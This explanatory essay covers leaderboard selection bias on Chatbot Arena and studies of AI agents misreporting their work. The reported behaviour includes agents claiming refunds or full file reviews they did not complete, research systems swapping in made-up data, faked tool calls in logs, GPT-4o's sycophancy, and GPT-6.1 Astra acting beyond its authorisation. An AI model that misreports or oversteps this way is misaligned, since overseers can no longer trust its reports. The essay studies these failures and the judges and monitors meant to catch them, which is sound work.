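In practice the variants usually differ in quality, so picking the top scorer also finds a better model. Suppose the true scores of 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points, and each is estimated from 3,000 votes with a standard error of 6.3. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or about 21, and the best one is on average 42 points above the variants' average. Luck accounts for only about 9 percent of the variance in measured scores (6.3² / 21²), and so for about 4 of the 42 points. The other 38 are a real advantage with Arena's voters and would appear again in a fresh test.

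In a simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 variants raised the best score by about 50 points. They treat the whole increase as selection bias. This is reasonable for judging whether a rival with a single submission competed on equal terms, but it exaggerates how far the published score overstates the chosen model's quality. With 3,000 votes per variant, luck alone would add only about 12 points, so most of the increase must come from the differences in quality that they assumed.

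They also ran two small experiments on the live site in March 2025. In the first, they submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a Cohere model, without telling Arena that they were identical. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. In the second, they submitted two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release. These scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. The gap between the identical copies is due to chance, and a gap of that size is ordinary when each score has a margin of error of about 20 points. The gap between the different versions could partly reflect a real difference in quality. The experiments show that picking the best of several scores can change a model's ranking, but one pair of each kind is too few to show how much it usually does.

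Testing private variants gives a developer data as well as scores. Singh and colleagues collected 5.9 percent of the site's prompts with one variant and 19.4 percent with three. To test the effect of such data, they trained three versions of a small model, with 0, 30 and 70 percent of the training examples taken from Arena battles. On ArenaHard, a set of 500 prompts from the site, the versions won 23.5, 42.7 and 49.9 percent of comparisons against one of Meta's models. Their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge test, did not improve (66.5, 64.4 and 65.9 percent). So even a real gain on the leaderboard may not carry over to other uses.

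### The operator's reply

Arena replied that its critics had greatly overstated the effect. The first version of their simulation showed a gain of 100 points or more, and Arena objected that it drew scores from a bell curve of arbitrary width. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, makes the same objection and puts the effect at about a tenth of the claimed size. The criticism was sound, and Singh and colleagues rebuilt the simulation on the Bradley-Terry model. They now report the 50 points for 20 variants, although a summary box in their paper still gives about 100 points for 10 variants.

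Arena estimated that luck would add about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. This is close to the 14 points in the table above, so the two sides nearly agree on the effect of luck but disagree about whether real differences between variants should count. Arena argued that any larger gain must come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best model is good. According to The Decoder, it also defended private testing as a legitimate way to find out which variant users prefer. These arguments answer the charge that the gains are fake, but they don't explain why the other variants' scores should stay hidden.

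Arena also pointed out that selection bias shrinks toward zero as new users vote. This is correct for the part due to luck, but it does not help anyone who reads the score on launch day. Arena replied that the identical copies had overlapping margins of error, so the difference between their scores could be due to chance. That is also correct, but the researchers objected that a developer could publish whichever score happened to be higher.

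Arena stated that any developer could submit as many variants as its capacity allowed. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI. This weakens the charge of favouritism, at least for developers who knew about the option, but it does not make the scores more accurate, because equal access would let every developer inflate its score by publishing only its best variant.

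Arena was partly right to deny that the policy was secret. In March 2024, LMSYS (2024) had published rules that let developers test unreleased models anonymously, receive the results privately and withdraw a model before its rating settled. But in its reply Arena promised to state explicitly that developers could test several variants, which suggests that the existing rules had not made this clear.

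Arena's remaining points have little to do with selective reporting. Arena said open models made up 40.9 percent of the leaderboard, not the 8.8 percent the researchers reported. The difference is largely one of definition, because the lower figure excludes models such as Llama, which anyone can download but which Singh and colleagues do not count as fully open source. Arena also noted, fairly, that the training experiment measured gains on ArenaHard, which uses an AI judge and a fixed set of prompts, so those gains may not appear on the live leaderboard.

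### Llama 4 and the new rules

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025, the Chatbot Arena leaderboard listed "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version Meta had customised to appeal to human voters. People who downloaded Maverick got a different model. Chatbot Arena's operator said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer and had not interpreted the site's policy as the operator expected (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The operator released more than 2,000 of the head-to-head results and added the downloadable version to the site so that users could rate it too.

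A new test of the experimental version would not have exposed this problem. Its score may have been accurate, but a company deciding whether to adopt Maverick needed to know how the downloadable version performed. An approver can catch such a switch only by checking that the version tested is the version up for approval.

By September 2025, LMArena (2025) had written into its policy that all developers may test multiple variants before release. If a developer releases a model after testing it anonymously, the leaderboard marks its score as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. The tag appeared on 18 September, according to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*. In its reply to the paper, Arena had promised to mark a model's score as provisional until it received 2,000 new votes if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The rule it adopted is broader, since it covers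 every anonymously tested model, but less exact, since it does not define "enough".

A later rule deals with the Llama 4 problem. Arena's policy as of April 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), lets a developer get a score up to two weeks before general release if users can chat with the model on Arena. The developer must confirm in writing that this model is identical to the one it will release, and Arena removes the model from the leaderboard if the two differ. Developers must give this confirmation only for these early releases, not for every model they have tested anonymously.

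As of October 2026, Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, still permits the practice that Singh and colleagues criticised. Developers may test as many variants as the site has capacity for and may withdraw any of them. Arena sends the results to the developer privately and does not commit to publishing the number of variants tested. Once a model is public, however, a test of it cannot be stopped, and Arena releases the score whatever it is.

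Arena now also shows the best and worst rank each model could have, given the confidence intervals. This helps readers see that neighbouring ranks may be ties, but it does not correct the confidence interval of a score that a developer picked from many.

Arena could remove the luck from a score picked as the best of several by counting only votes cast after the model's release. It made a similar correction in July 2026, when it recalculated the scores of Claude Fable 5, an Anthropic model, on four leaderboards from votes cast on or after 1 July. Readers would still not know how many variants the developer had tried.

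## AI agents that report success on work they did not finish

An AI agent does a task and then writes the account of it, and the person who accepts the work may read nothing else. Often nothing outside the agent measures the work. On Chatbot Arena, by contrast, a developer can choose which scores the public sees, but the scores come from other people's votes. Researchers can check an agent's account because agent software usually keeps a trace log, a step-by-step record of what the agent did, separate from the agent's summary. In some test environments, a program can also inspect the result, such as the database the agent was supposed to change.

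### False success in customer service

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, studied false success, in which an agent claims to have completed a task but the state of the system shows that it did not. For example, an airline's agent tells a customer that a $686 refund is on its way, but the database contains no refund. Most of the evidence comes from tau2-bench, a public benchmark in which an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a phone company and uses tools to change bookings, orders or settings. A program then judges the result by comparing the final state of the system with the correct one, regardless of what the agent wrote.

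Advani collected 9,876 runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. Advani sorted these failures by matching text patterns in the agent's last message. Phrases such as "has been processed" counted as a claim of success, and phrases such as "I am unable to" counted as an honest failure. Messages with both or neither counted as unclear. A person who read 200 of these runs agreed with the sorting in 91.5 percent of them.

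| Setting | Runs | Failures | False success | Honest failure | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | 1,797 | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| Retail | 4,029 | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
| Telecom | 4,050 | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |

The share of failures that ended in a false claim ranged from 13 percent for GPT-5.2 to 79 percent for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The Qwen model writes out its reasoning before it answers, but this did not help. In the runs Advani inspected, the model wrote about why the action should have worked and did not check whether it had.

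These percentages are shares of failed runs, but someone who reads an agent's message does not know whether the run failed. If every successful run also ended with a claim of success, then 616 of 8,762 such claims were false, or 7 percent. For the airline, the figure was about 11 percent. On that assumption, a claim of success is evidence that the run succeeded, since it lowers the chance of failure from the overall rate of 17.5 percent to 7 percent.

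The patterns match only wording, so the count may include agents that failed the task but truthfully reported what they did. For example, an agent may have cancelled a booking against the airline's rules and then accurately reported the cancellation.

In Advani's second benchmark, AppWorld, agents carry out tasks in simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping, and finish by writing "success" or "fail" into a database field, so the result does not depend on how a report is worded. Agents wrote "success" in 1,425 (76 percent) of the 1,879 failed runs that had such an entry. The figure comes from older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and covers only two of the four agent designs. Advani left out the other two because they wrote "success" whenever they finished, regardless of the outcome. An approver should give no weight to a "success" entry from an agent like that.

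### Whether verification explains the 3 percent

In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the system. In the telecom tasks, the simulated customer can also operate the phone and see whether it works. This might suppress false claims, because when an agent announces a repair, the customer may reply that the phone is still offline.

Advani presents this as a hypothesis, because the benchmark has only one such setting and it produced just 15 false successes. Telecom tasks also differ in that they involve finding a fault, while the others mostly involve carrying out a transaction. Some of the text patterns suit refunds and bookings better than repairs, so they would miss a sentence such as "your data is working again". Such misses alone are unlikely to explain the gap, because even if every unclear telecom message were a false claim, the share would be 21 percent, less than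 half the airline share.

A better test would be to run the same tasks with and without a customer who can check the result. Tau2-bench has a version of the telecom tasks with no simulated customer. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) shows a run of that version in which the agent declared the task finished at a connection speed of 27.5 megabits per second, when the task required at least 200. One run proves little, but we would learn much more about the cause from comparing the two versions across many runs than from the 3 percent.

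### Why AI judges missed false claims

A company with thousands of agent runs a day cannot have people read them all. The common substitute is an AI judge, a second language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the task succeeded. Advani tested five judges on 295 tau2-bench runs, under several sets of instructions. The measure was the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real one. The best score was 0.64, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

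One reason is that the judges trusted confident language. On a scale from 0 to 1, they rated runs that ended with a claim of success 0.27 to 0.36 higher for completion than runs that ended with an admission of failure, regardless of what had happened. A judge is right to mark a run as failed when the agent admits failure, but these judges had little other basis for detecting failure when the agent did not admit it.

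Confident language cannot be the whole explanation, however. The 0.64 came from a test in which Advani had removed the agent's final message. When the judges saw only the customer's requests, the tool calls and their results, with none of the agent's own words, the best score was 0.61. Giving the judges the full task specification, including the expected actions, did not help either (0.63). So the judges missed many failures that they had enough information to spot. On AppWorld, where the judges saw only a list of the agent's calls to the apps, the best score was 0.54. There they seem to have taken a long list of calls as a sign that the work was finished.

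Advani got better results with a much simpler program, a classifier trained on the words and word pairs in the transcripts, which scored about 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. If human reviewers check the 10 percent of runs ranked most suspicious, they find 72 percent of the false successes with the classifier's ranking and 13 percent with the best judge's. However, half of the classifier's alarms are false, and its score fell below 0.70 when Advani trained it on airline tasks and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. Because the classifier relies on wording that tends to appear in false successes, it can help reviewers choose which runs to check but cannot confirm that a refund exists.

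### Reviews of files the agent never opened

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked agents to review a set of files and then checked which files the agents had opened, without judging whether the work was right. The five tasks were a sprint-planning brief, a check of mathematical proofs, a security audit, an infrastructure review and a decision on whether to release a payments service. The files in each task were together short enough for every model to take in at once, so an agent had no need to skip any.

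The researchers ran twelve models 20 times on each task. Eight commercial models ran in their makers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models, which anyone can download, ran in Anthropic's Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused three tasks, which left 1,140 runs. A file counted as opened if even one line unique to it appeared in the results of the agent's tool calls. Even by this lenient standard, agents left at least one file unopened in 67.9 percent of runs.

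Claude Opus 4.8 then sorted the incomplete reviews by what the agent reported about its coverage. This was easier than the task Advani's judges had, because the researchers gave Claude a list of the unopened files. The table shows some of the twelve models.

| Model | Incomplete reviews | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Claimed a full review | Misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 of 100 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
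| GLM-5.3 | 60 of 100 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 of 100 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok 4.6 | 82 of 100 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 of 100 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 78 of 100 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96% |
| All twelve models | 774 of 1,140 | 152 | 213 | 409 | 80% |

"Misleading" covers both false claims and silence. Including silence seems fair because the instructions asked the agents to say how they had scoped the review.

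The figures also show that a report that mentioned no gap was almost no evidence of a complete review. If none of the reports on the 366 complete reviews mentioned a gap, then 988 reports mentioned none, and only 37 percent of those described a complete review. A reader could have put the chance at 32 percent without seeing any report.

Smyth and colleagues had planted one to four defects in each set of files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58 percent of them, compared with 32 percent for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed 77 percent, but their readers knew that someone still had to check the rest.

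Delegating work did not make the reports more honest. In a further 1,200 runs, the researchers either required six of the models to delegate parts of the review to subagents, which are additional copies of the agent working under it, or forbade them to. Delegation produced more complete reviews, but among those that were still incomplete, 83 to 100 percent, depending on the model, did not disclose the gap. When the main agent delegates, it writes its report partly from the subagents' summaries.

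These rates come from demanding reviews. The researchers built large, nested sets of files partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the tasks by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

When an agent leaves out a failure, the cause is more likely to be its training than the fear of blame that might motivate an engineer. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this could happen. The graders that score an agent's work during training may be unable to distinguish finished work from a convincing report of it, so the agent gets the same reward for either. Or the training tasks may be so easy that the agent always finishes them, so training never teaches it the difference between doing the work and saying it has. The researchers tested neither explanation, but they note that OpenAI attributed false claims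 by its earlier model o3 about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

Agents also sometimes report less progress than they have made. Wang and colleagues told agents on tau2-bench to end each message to the customer with a tag for the stage the task had reached. When the researchers ignored formatting errors, GPT-6 Astra's tag was right at every mid-task checkpoint, but at only 48 percent of checkpoints where the task was complete. At the rest, it named an earlier stage. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 showed the same pattern. Some of these errors came from tasks that end with a transfer to a human, where an agent could reasonably regard the customer's problem as unsolved.

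### Reports to real developers

Benchmarks do not show how often agents mislead people in ordinary work. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) used SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between software developers and coding agents. They call a report unfaithful if it makes a false or unsupported claim about the agent's own actions or results.

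To find clear examples, they looked for cases in which a developer challenged an agent's claim and the agent then admitted it was wrong. This gave 395 claims, and they could classify 339 of them by checking the log. They found eleven types in four groups. The groups' shares add up to more than 100 percent because some claims belong to two groups.

| Group | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
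| Overstated success | 69.3% | An agent passed 225 tests and reported "Done", but had sent the change to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | An agent reported 14 open to-do items when there were 10 |
| Faulty explanations | 12.4% | An agent blamed one audio function for a silent player without isolating the cause |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | An agent reported a fix as "deployed and healthy" on the strength of a health check of the old version |

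Much of the work behind these reports was real. The 225 tests had passed, and the old version was healthy. A reviewer who asked for evidence would have received true evidence, but it would have supported a different claim from the one in the report.

The shares in this table come from a selected sample. A claim was included only if the developer noticed a problem and complained, the agent conceded, and the log had enough detail to show whether the claim was false. Developers notice when a program still crashes, but they may never find out that an explanation was wrong. Overstated success may therefore make up a smaller share of all false claims than of those in the sample. Agents may also concede too easily when challenged, though the researchers guarded against this by checking each claim against the log.

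To measure how common the problem is without this bias, they drew 435 work reports at random, regardless of complaints, and found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of them, or 37 percent. One author labelled the reports and another checked the labels. The true share in this sample could be higher, because they did not count a claim as unfaithful if they could not settle it from the logs. But the developers had all chosen to publish their session logs, so the figure may not hold for private company code.

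Yang and colleagues then built a detector from GPT-6 Astra and their list of types. It picks out each checkable claim in a report and compares it with the log up to that point. On 2,356 claims from the random sample, it caught 87 percent of the unfaithful ones, and 91 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. When the researchers simply asked the same model to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60 percent, and 79 percent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful.

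These results are much better than those of Advani's judges, all of which were models from 2025 or earlier. The tasks also differ, since Yang and colleagues' detector checks whether the log supports a particular sentence, while Advani's judges had to decide whether a whole task had succeeded. The detector's score may be somewhat too high, because its designers also wrote the labels and may have made the same mistakes in both.

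### Automated research systems

Some agents carry out whole research projects and write a paper at the end. They can run many experiments with little effort and report only the best. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah tested two such systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025). The researchers invented a task that could not have been in either system's training data. The system had to learn a hidden rule that accepts or rejects sequences of coloured shapes.

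Machine learning researchers normally split their data into three parts. They fit a method on the training set, choose between methods on the validation set, and use the test set once, at the end, to measure the method they chose. If they instead choose the method with the highest test score, luck inflates that score, as it does for the highest-scoring of several private variants on Chatbot Arena.

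Luo and colleagues took five experiments from each of 20 projects and ranked them from best to worst on the training, validation and test sets. They had the system's selection step pick one to take forward. Then they reversed the test scores, so that the experiment with the best training and validation scores had the worst test score, and ran the selection again. A system that used only training and validation scores would make the same choice both times.

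| System | Picked the best, true scores | Picked the best, reversed test scores | Picked the worst, true scores | Picked the worst, reversed test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82.0% | 31.5% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems were sensitive to the test scores, The AI Scientist v2 much more so. The selection step should not have had access to those scores, even if it is reasonable to avoid an experiment because its combination of a high validation score and a low test score looks suspicious.

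The experiment shows that the bias exists but does not measure how much it inflates a published result, which depends on the size of the test set. With 10,000 test examples and a true accuracy of 70 percent, the standard error is about 0.46 percentage points. The best of five equally good methods would then score about half a point too high on average, if their errors were independent. With 500 examples, it would score about 2.4 points too high. A system that tries hundreds of methods on a small test set could therefore report a sizeable improvement due only to chance.

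The researchers also looked for three other faults and mostly did not find them in the form they had expected. Neither Agent Laboratory nor The AI Scientist v2 trained on the test data. Neither seemed to choose between two equally valid measures according to which looked better, although both made arbitrary choices that depended partly on the order of the measures in the instructions. They also did not pick the datasets on which their own methods did well. Agent Laboratory usually took the first four on the list. When The AI Scientist v2 could see the best previous scores, however, it took 47 percent of its choices from the easiest group of datasets, compared with 18 percent when it could not.

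The search for training on test data exposed a different problem. Luo and colleagues had secretly flipped 20 or 30 percent of the test labels, so even the correct rule should have scored only about 80 or 70 percent. The AI Scientist v2 still reported 100 percent in three of its 20 runs, after replacing the supplied data with a smaller sample or with made-up data. Agent Laboratory did something similar in two runs, and neither of the resulting papers mentioned it, so readers could not have discovered the substitution.

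### Checking the log and the state of the system

Luo and colleagues measured how much the log helps a reviewer. For each of the four faults, they assembled 200 projects, half with the fault and half without. They told an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, what to look for and gave it either the paper alone or the paper with the trace log and code.

| Material for the auditor | Correct verdicts | Faulty projects flagged | Sound projects flagged |
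|---|---|---|---|
| Paper alone | 51.4% | 47.0% | 44.3% |
| Paper, trace log and code | 74.0% | 78.3% | 30.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor flagged faulty and sound projects almost equally often, so its flags were almost uninformative. With the log and code as well, it flagged 78.3 percent of faulty projects and 30.0 percent of sound ones, so a flag multiplied the odds of a fault by about 2.6. Even so, if one project in ten had the fault, only about 22 percent of flagged projects would be faulty.

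The experiment used one AI auditor and no human reviewers, and the auditor knew which fault to look for. Faults such as training on test data were too rare in the real projects, so the researchers planted them by altering the code and the logs. Real faults may be harder to find than planted ones. The direction of the result is still easy to believe, because when an author runs five experiments and reports only one, the paper contains no evidence of the other four.

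Logs also have limits. Yang and colleagues could not settle 56 of their 395 disputed claims (14 percent) because the records did not show the relevant state of the work. A log can also show that an agent opened a file but not how much of it the agent took into account. In Smyth and colleagues' study, 18 percent of the runs that opened every file had read less than half of the lines.

A reviewer also cannot trust a log that the agent can alter. Smyth and colleagues cite a report by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, on agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The logging software therefore has to run where the agent cannot write to it, and someone has to preserve the logs after an incident.

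Checking the state of the system directly avoids some of these problems. If the agent says it has issued a refund, a program can look for the refund. But the program has to compare the system against the right result, which comes with a benchmark but which somebody has to specify for each task in ordinary work. A state check can also pass an agent that reached the right result in the wrong way. Advani cites a study of an earlier version of the customer-service benchmark, in which 27 to 78 percent of the runs counted as successes had broken a required procedure, for example by skipping a policy check. An approver who also cares how the agent reached the result needs a check of the procedure as well.

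### Training models to confess

Another approach is to make the agent's own account more honest. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment with a version of its model GPT-5 Thinking. After the model answers, the developer can ask it for a second output, called a confession. The confession lists the instructions the answer should have followed, whether the model followed each one, and anything it was unsure about.

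During training, a separate grader scores the confession only for honesty, and this score does not affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheats on a task can therefore keep the reward for the task and earn another for admitting that it cheated. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI researchers who compare this to an "anonymous tip line" on which the model reports itself.

In one of OpenAI's examples, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, although the counts were wrong. In its confession, it wrote that it had not met the requirement.

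Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke an instruction and then failed to confess in 4.4 percent of cases on average. OpenAI defines this as a share of all cases, not of violations, so the share of violations the model failed to confess depends on how often it broke instructions. That share would be about 9 percent if the model broke instructions in half of the cases, and 22 percent if it did so in a fifth.

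OpenAI also tested whether the model would learn to cheat on the confession itself. It trained the model with an easily fooled grader that scored both its answers and its confessions. The answers got worse while their scores rose, but the confessions became more accurate, until the model admitted nearly all its violations. OpenAI thinks this happened because telling the truth is usually easier than inventing a consistent story that will satisfy a grader. This is encouraging, but the company describes the work as a small proof of concept and does not know whether the result will hold with more training.

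A model cannot confess a mistake it has not noticed, and OpenAI says most of the missed violations were of this kind. Confessions may therefore reveal the unopened files more reliably than some of the failed refunds. An agent that skipped a file can check its record of tool calls, whereas an agent that misunderstood the refund policy may believe it did the job.

OpenAI had earlier tried a simpler form of the idea on o3's false claims. It trained the model on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting that it could not do them. Smyth and colleagues point out that the GPT-5.6 models, released after this work, still misled the reader in 93.6 percent of the reviews they left incomplete. Training a model to admit that a task is impossible may not teach it to admit that it stopped halfway through a task it could have finished. This result does not count against confessions, however, because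 Smyth and colleagues read the agents' ordinary reports and never asked for separate confessions.

Yang and colleagues warn that an agent that loses reward for every false claim may learn to claim very little and leave out work it did, and that an agent trained against an imperfect detector may learn to evade it. They suggest scoring the report separately from the task, and comparing overstated, accurate and overcautious reports of the same finished work. All three should get the same task score, but only the accurate report should get full marks for honesty.

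## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: approval on favourable metrics

Approvers can be misled even when nobody hides the unfavourable evidence. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, after the update had done well in tests and user trials. Some of OpenAI's own testers had said the model's behaviour seemed slightly off. OpenAI withdrew the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them even when they were wrong.

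OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it had seen problems in the model's behaviour, and that night it changed the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation) to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

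OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong. The first, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared in the week of the rollback and blamed too much attention to short-term user feedback. It did not mention the testers' doubts or the decision to launch despite them. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a commentary from the time, called the explanation "paper thin", and Willison (2025) also found it thin. The second account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and covered both the testers' doubts and the launch decision. Willison compared it to a good engineering report on an outage.

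### What the approvers knew

OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model to favour those that score well. The score combines several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself. OpenAI initially assessed that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

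Before the launch, the company had four kinds of evidence about how the model behaved with ordinary users, if one counts the missing kind.

| Evidence | What it showed | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests on fixed sets of prompts, covering maths, coding, chat and personality | Results "generally looked good" | Scores |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | Users seemed to like it | Ratings, preferences and usage |
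| Conversations with expert testers | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about tone and style | Impressions |
| Tests for sycophancy | None existed in the approval process | None |

OpenAI also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but these were mostly about harm by malicious users. It tested for deception and hallucination (confident false statements) mainly to track progress, so a bad result would not normally have stopped a release.

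OpenAI describes the final decision as a choice between the good metrics and the testers' "subjective flags". It launched the update because trial users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI does not name the person who made the decision in either account.

### Why the good results were weak evidence

The user trial could not distinguish a helpful model from a flattering one, because it measured which answers users liked, and people tend to like answers that agree with them. The update had also trained the model on the same kind of approval, so a good trial result showed that the model had learned to win approval, but not whether it had become more helpful.

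The testers' vague complaint may have been more informative than the trial. Suppose one update in ten makes a model seriously sycophantic, and trial users like 90 percent of the sycophantic updates and 90 percent of the others. A good trial result then leaves the risk of sycophancy at 10 percent. Suppose also that testers complain about 60 percent of sycophantic updates and 20 percent of the others. A complaint then triples the odds of sycophancy from 1:9 to 1:3, which raises the risk to 25 percent. At that risk, delaying the update for more tests is worthwhile if launching a bad update does more than three times as much damage as delaying a good one.

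These numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on how often testers complain about sound updates. If they complain about half of those updates, a complaint raises the risk only to about 12 percent. OpenAI has not said how many testers had doubts in April 2025 or how often they had raised similar doubts about earlier updates that turned out well. A company that stopped every launch because something felt off might never launch anything. The warning also looks clearer in hindsight, and the testers had not identified the problem as sycophancy.

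Besides launching or cancelling, the approvers could have taken a few days to ask the testers for the conversations that bothered them and run the same prompts on the old version. They might then have had a count of how often each version gave troubling responses, rather than only the testers' impression.

Impressions carry less weight than metrics in an approval meeting because nobody can chart them or compare them with last month's figures. A harm that nobody measures is even easier to overlook, because no bad results appear in the report and it looks favourable. OpenAI's staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance on chatbots. Its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, also discouraged sycophancy. But nobody had turned these concerns into a test that new versions had to pass.

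OpenAI's most formal approval rules covered dangers other than flattery. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published ten days before the release was complete, set out which dangerous capabilities the company would track, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The criteria for tracking a risk included that it be severe and measurable. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for these capabilities, the company's leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees them. It is reasonable to reserve this process for the worst dangers, and flattery would not have qualified. However, OpenAI admitted that its review of ordinary behaviour was less formal and less robust.

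### What OpenAI promised, and what it has done since

The second account listed changes to the approval process. Three later episodes provide some evidence about these changes. The most important is the September 2026 decision to shelve a planned model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after unfavourable tests.

The other two are smaller. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks and given to a limited number of OpenAI staff. The model failed in ways that the existing pre-launch tests did not cover, so OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and on the same day published its *Safety overview* (2026), which put the model's dangerous cyber capabilities first.

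| Promise of May 2025 | Later evidence |
|---|---|
| Treat behaviour such as deception as a reason to block a launch | OpenAI did so with GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Block a launch on testers' judgment even when the metrics look good | The Astra case does not test this, because the metrics were bad |
| Give more weight to spot checks by experts | Hard to observe from outside |
| Add tests for sycophancy to the approval process | Unverified |
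| Let volunteers try some updates early, in an "alpha" phase | Unverified |
| Improve the offline tests | OpenAI added tests in 2026 after the long-task model failed |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations | Met for one major launch, GPT-6 Astra; unverified for small updates |

OpenAI may have kept these promises even if no one has verified that it did. Some would be hard to break, since OpenAI said only that it planned an alpha phase "in some cases". The last promise is the easiest for readers to check, because they can compare changes in ChatGPT's behaviour with the release notes.

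The second promise matters most because it directly addresses the mistake of April 2025. Only another launch with good metrics and worried testers would show whether the company will keep it.

Tests can still miss new behaviour, as they did with the long-task model. But this time the company found the failures during limited internal use, before millions of people had the model.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

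OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. On 28 September the Wall Street Journal reported that the company had dropped the plan, and Veja's *O que levou a OpenAI a abandonar lançamento de novo sistema* notes that OpenAI confirmed this the same day.

Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, explained the decision on the record. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, from the newsletter thezvi, quotes the Journal's account of the interview, which describes two ways the model was worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. It was more deceptive, in that it did not always tell users truthfully what it had and had not done. Coding agents have made similar false reports about their work, but here the developer found the problem before release. The model also did worse on what OpenAI calls scope authorization. It went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes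 tried to use outside tools even when this might be unsafe.

NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had also become less prone to "model laziness", or giving up when a task gets hard. This improvement and the faults may be connected, because a model that persists through obstacles may also persist when it should stop and ask. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between persistence and keeping the model within its authorisation. A launch memo that reported only how many hard tasks the model finished could have presented the same behaviour as progress.

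Little of this account rests on unnamed sources. Jain spoke openly about both faults, and *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes the remark that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on them. The press coverage names neither a source for the plan to put the model into ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex nor the researchers who raised the concerns.

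Outsiders know much less about the evidence. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that Jain mentioned two safety evaluations on which the model did worse, but does not identify them. The coverage gives no scores, so readers cannot tell how much more deceptive the model was. They also cannot tell what the passing threshold was, whether OpenAI had set it before seeing the results, or how many other tests the model passed.

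The two decisions therefore do not prove that OpenAI's process improved. The 2026 decision was easier in one important way, because the company had measures of deception and scope and could compare the new model with its predecessor, whereas in 2025 it had no measure of sycophancy. OpenAI may also have had less to lose by waiting in 2026, since GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month and the company hoped to train further models from the same base model. Companies also have reason to publicise a cancelled launch, and nobody outside OpenAI can say how many models with similar results it has released.

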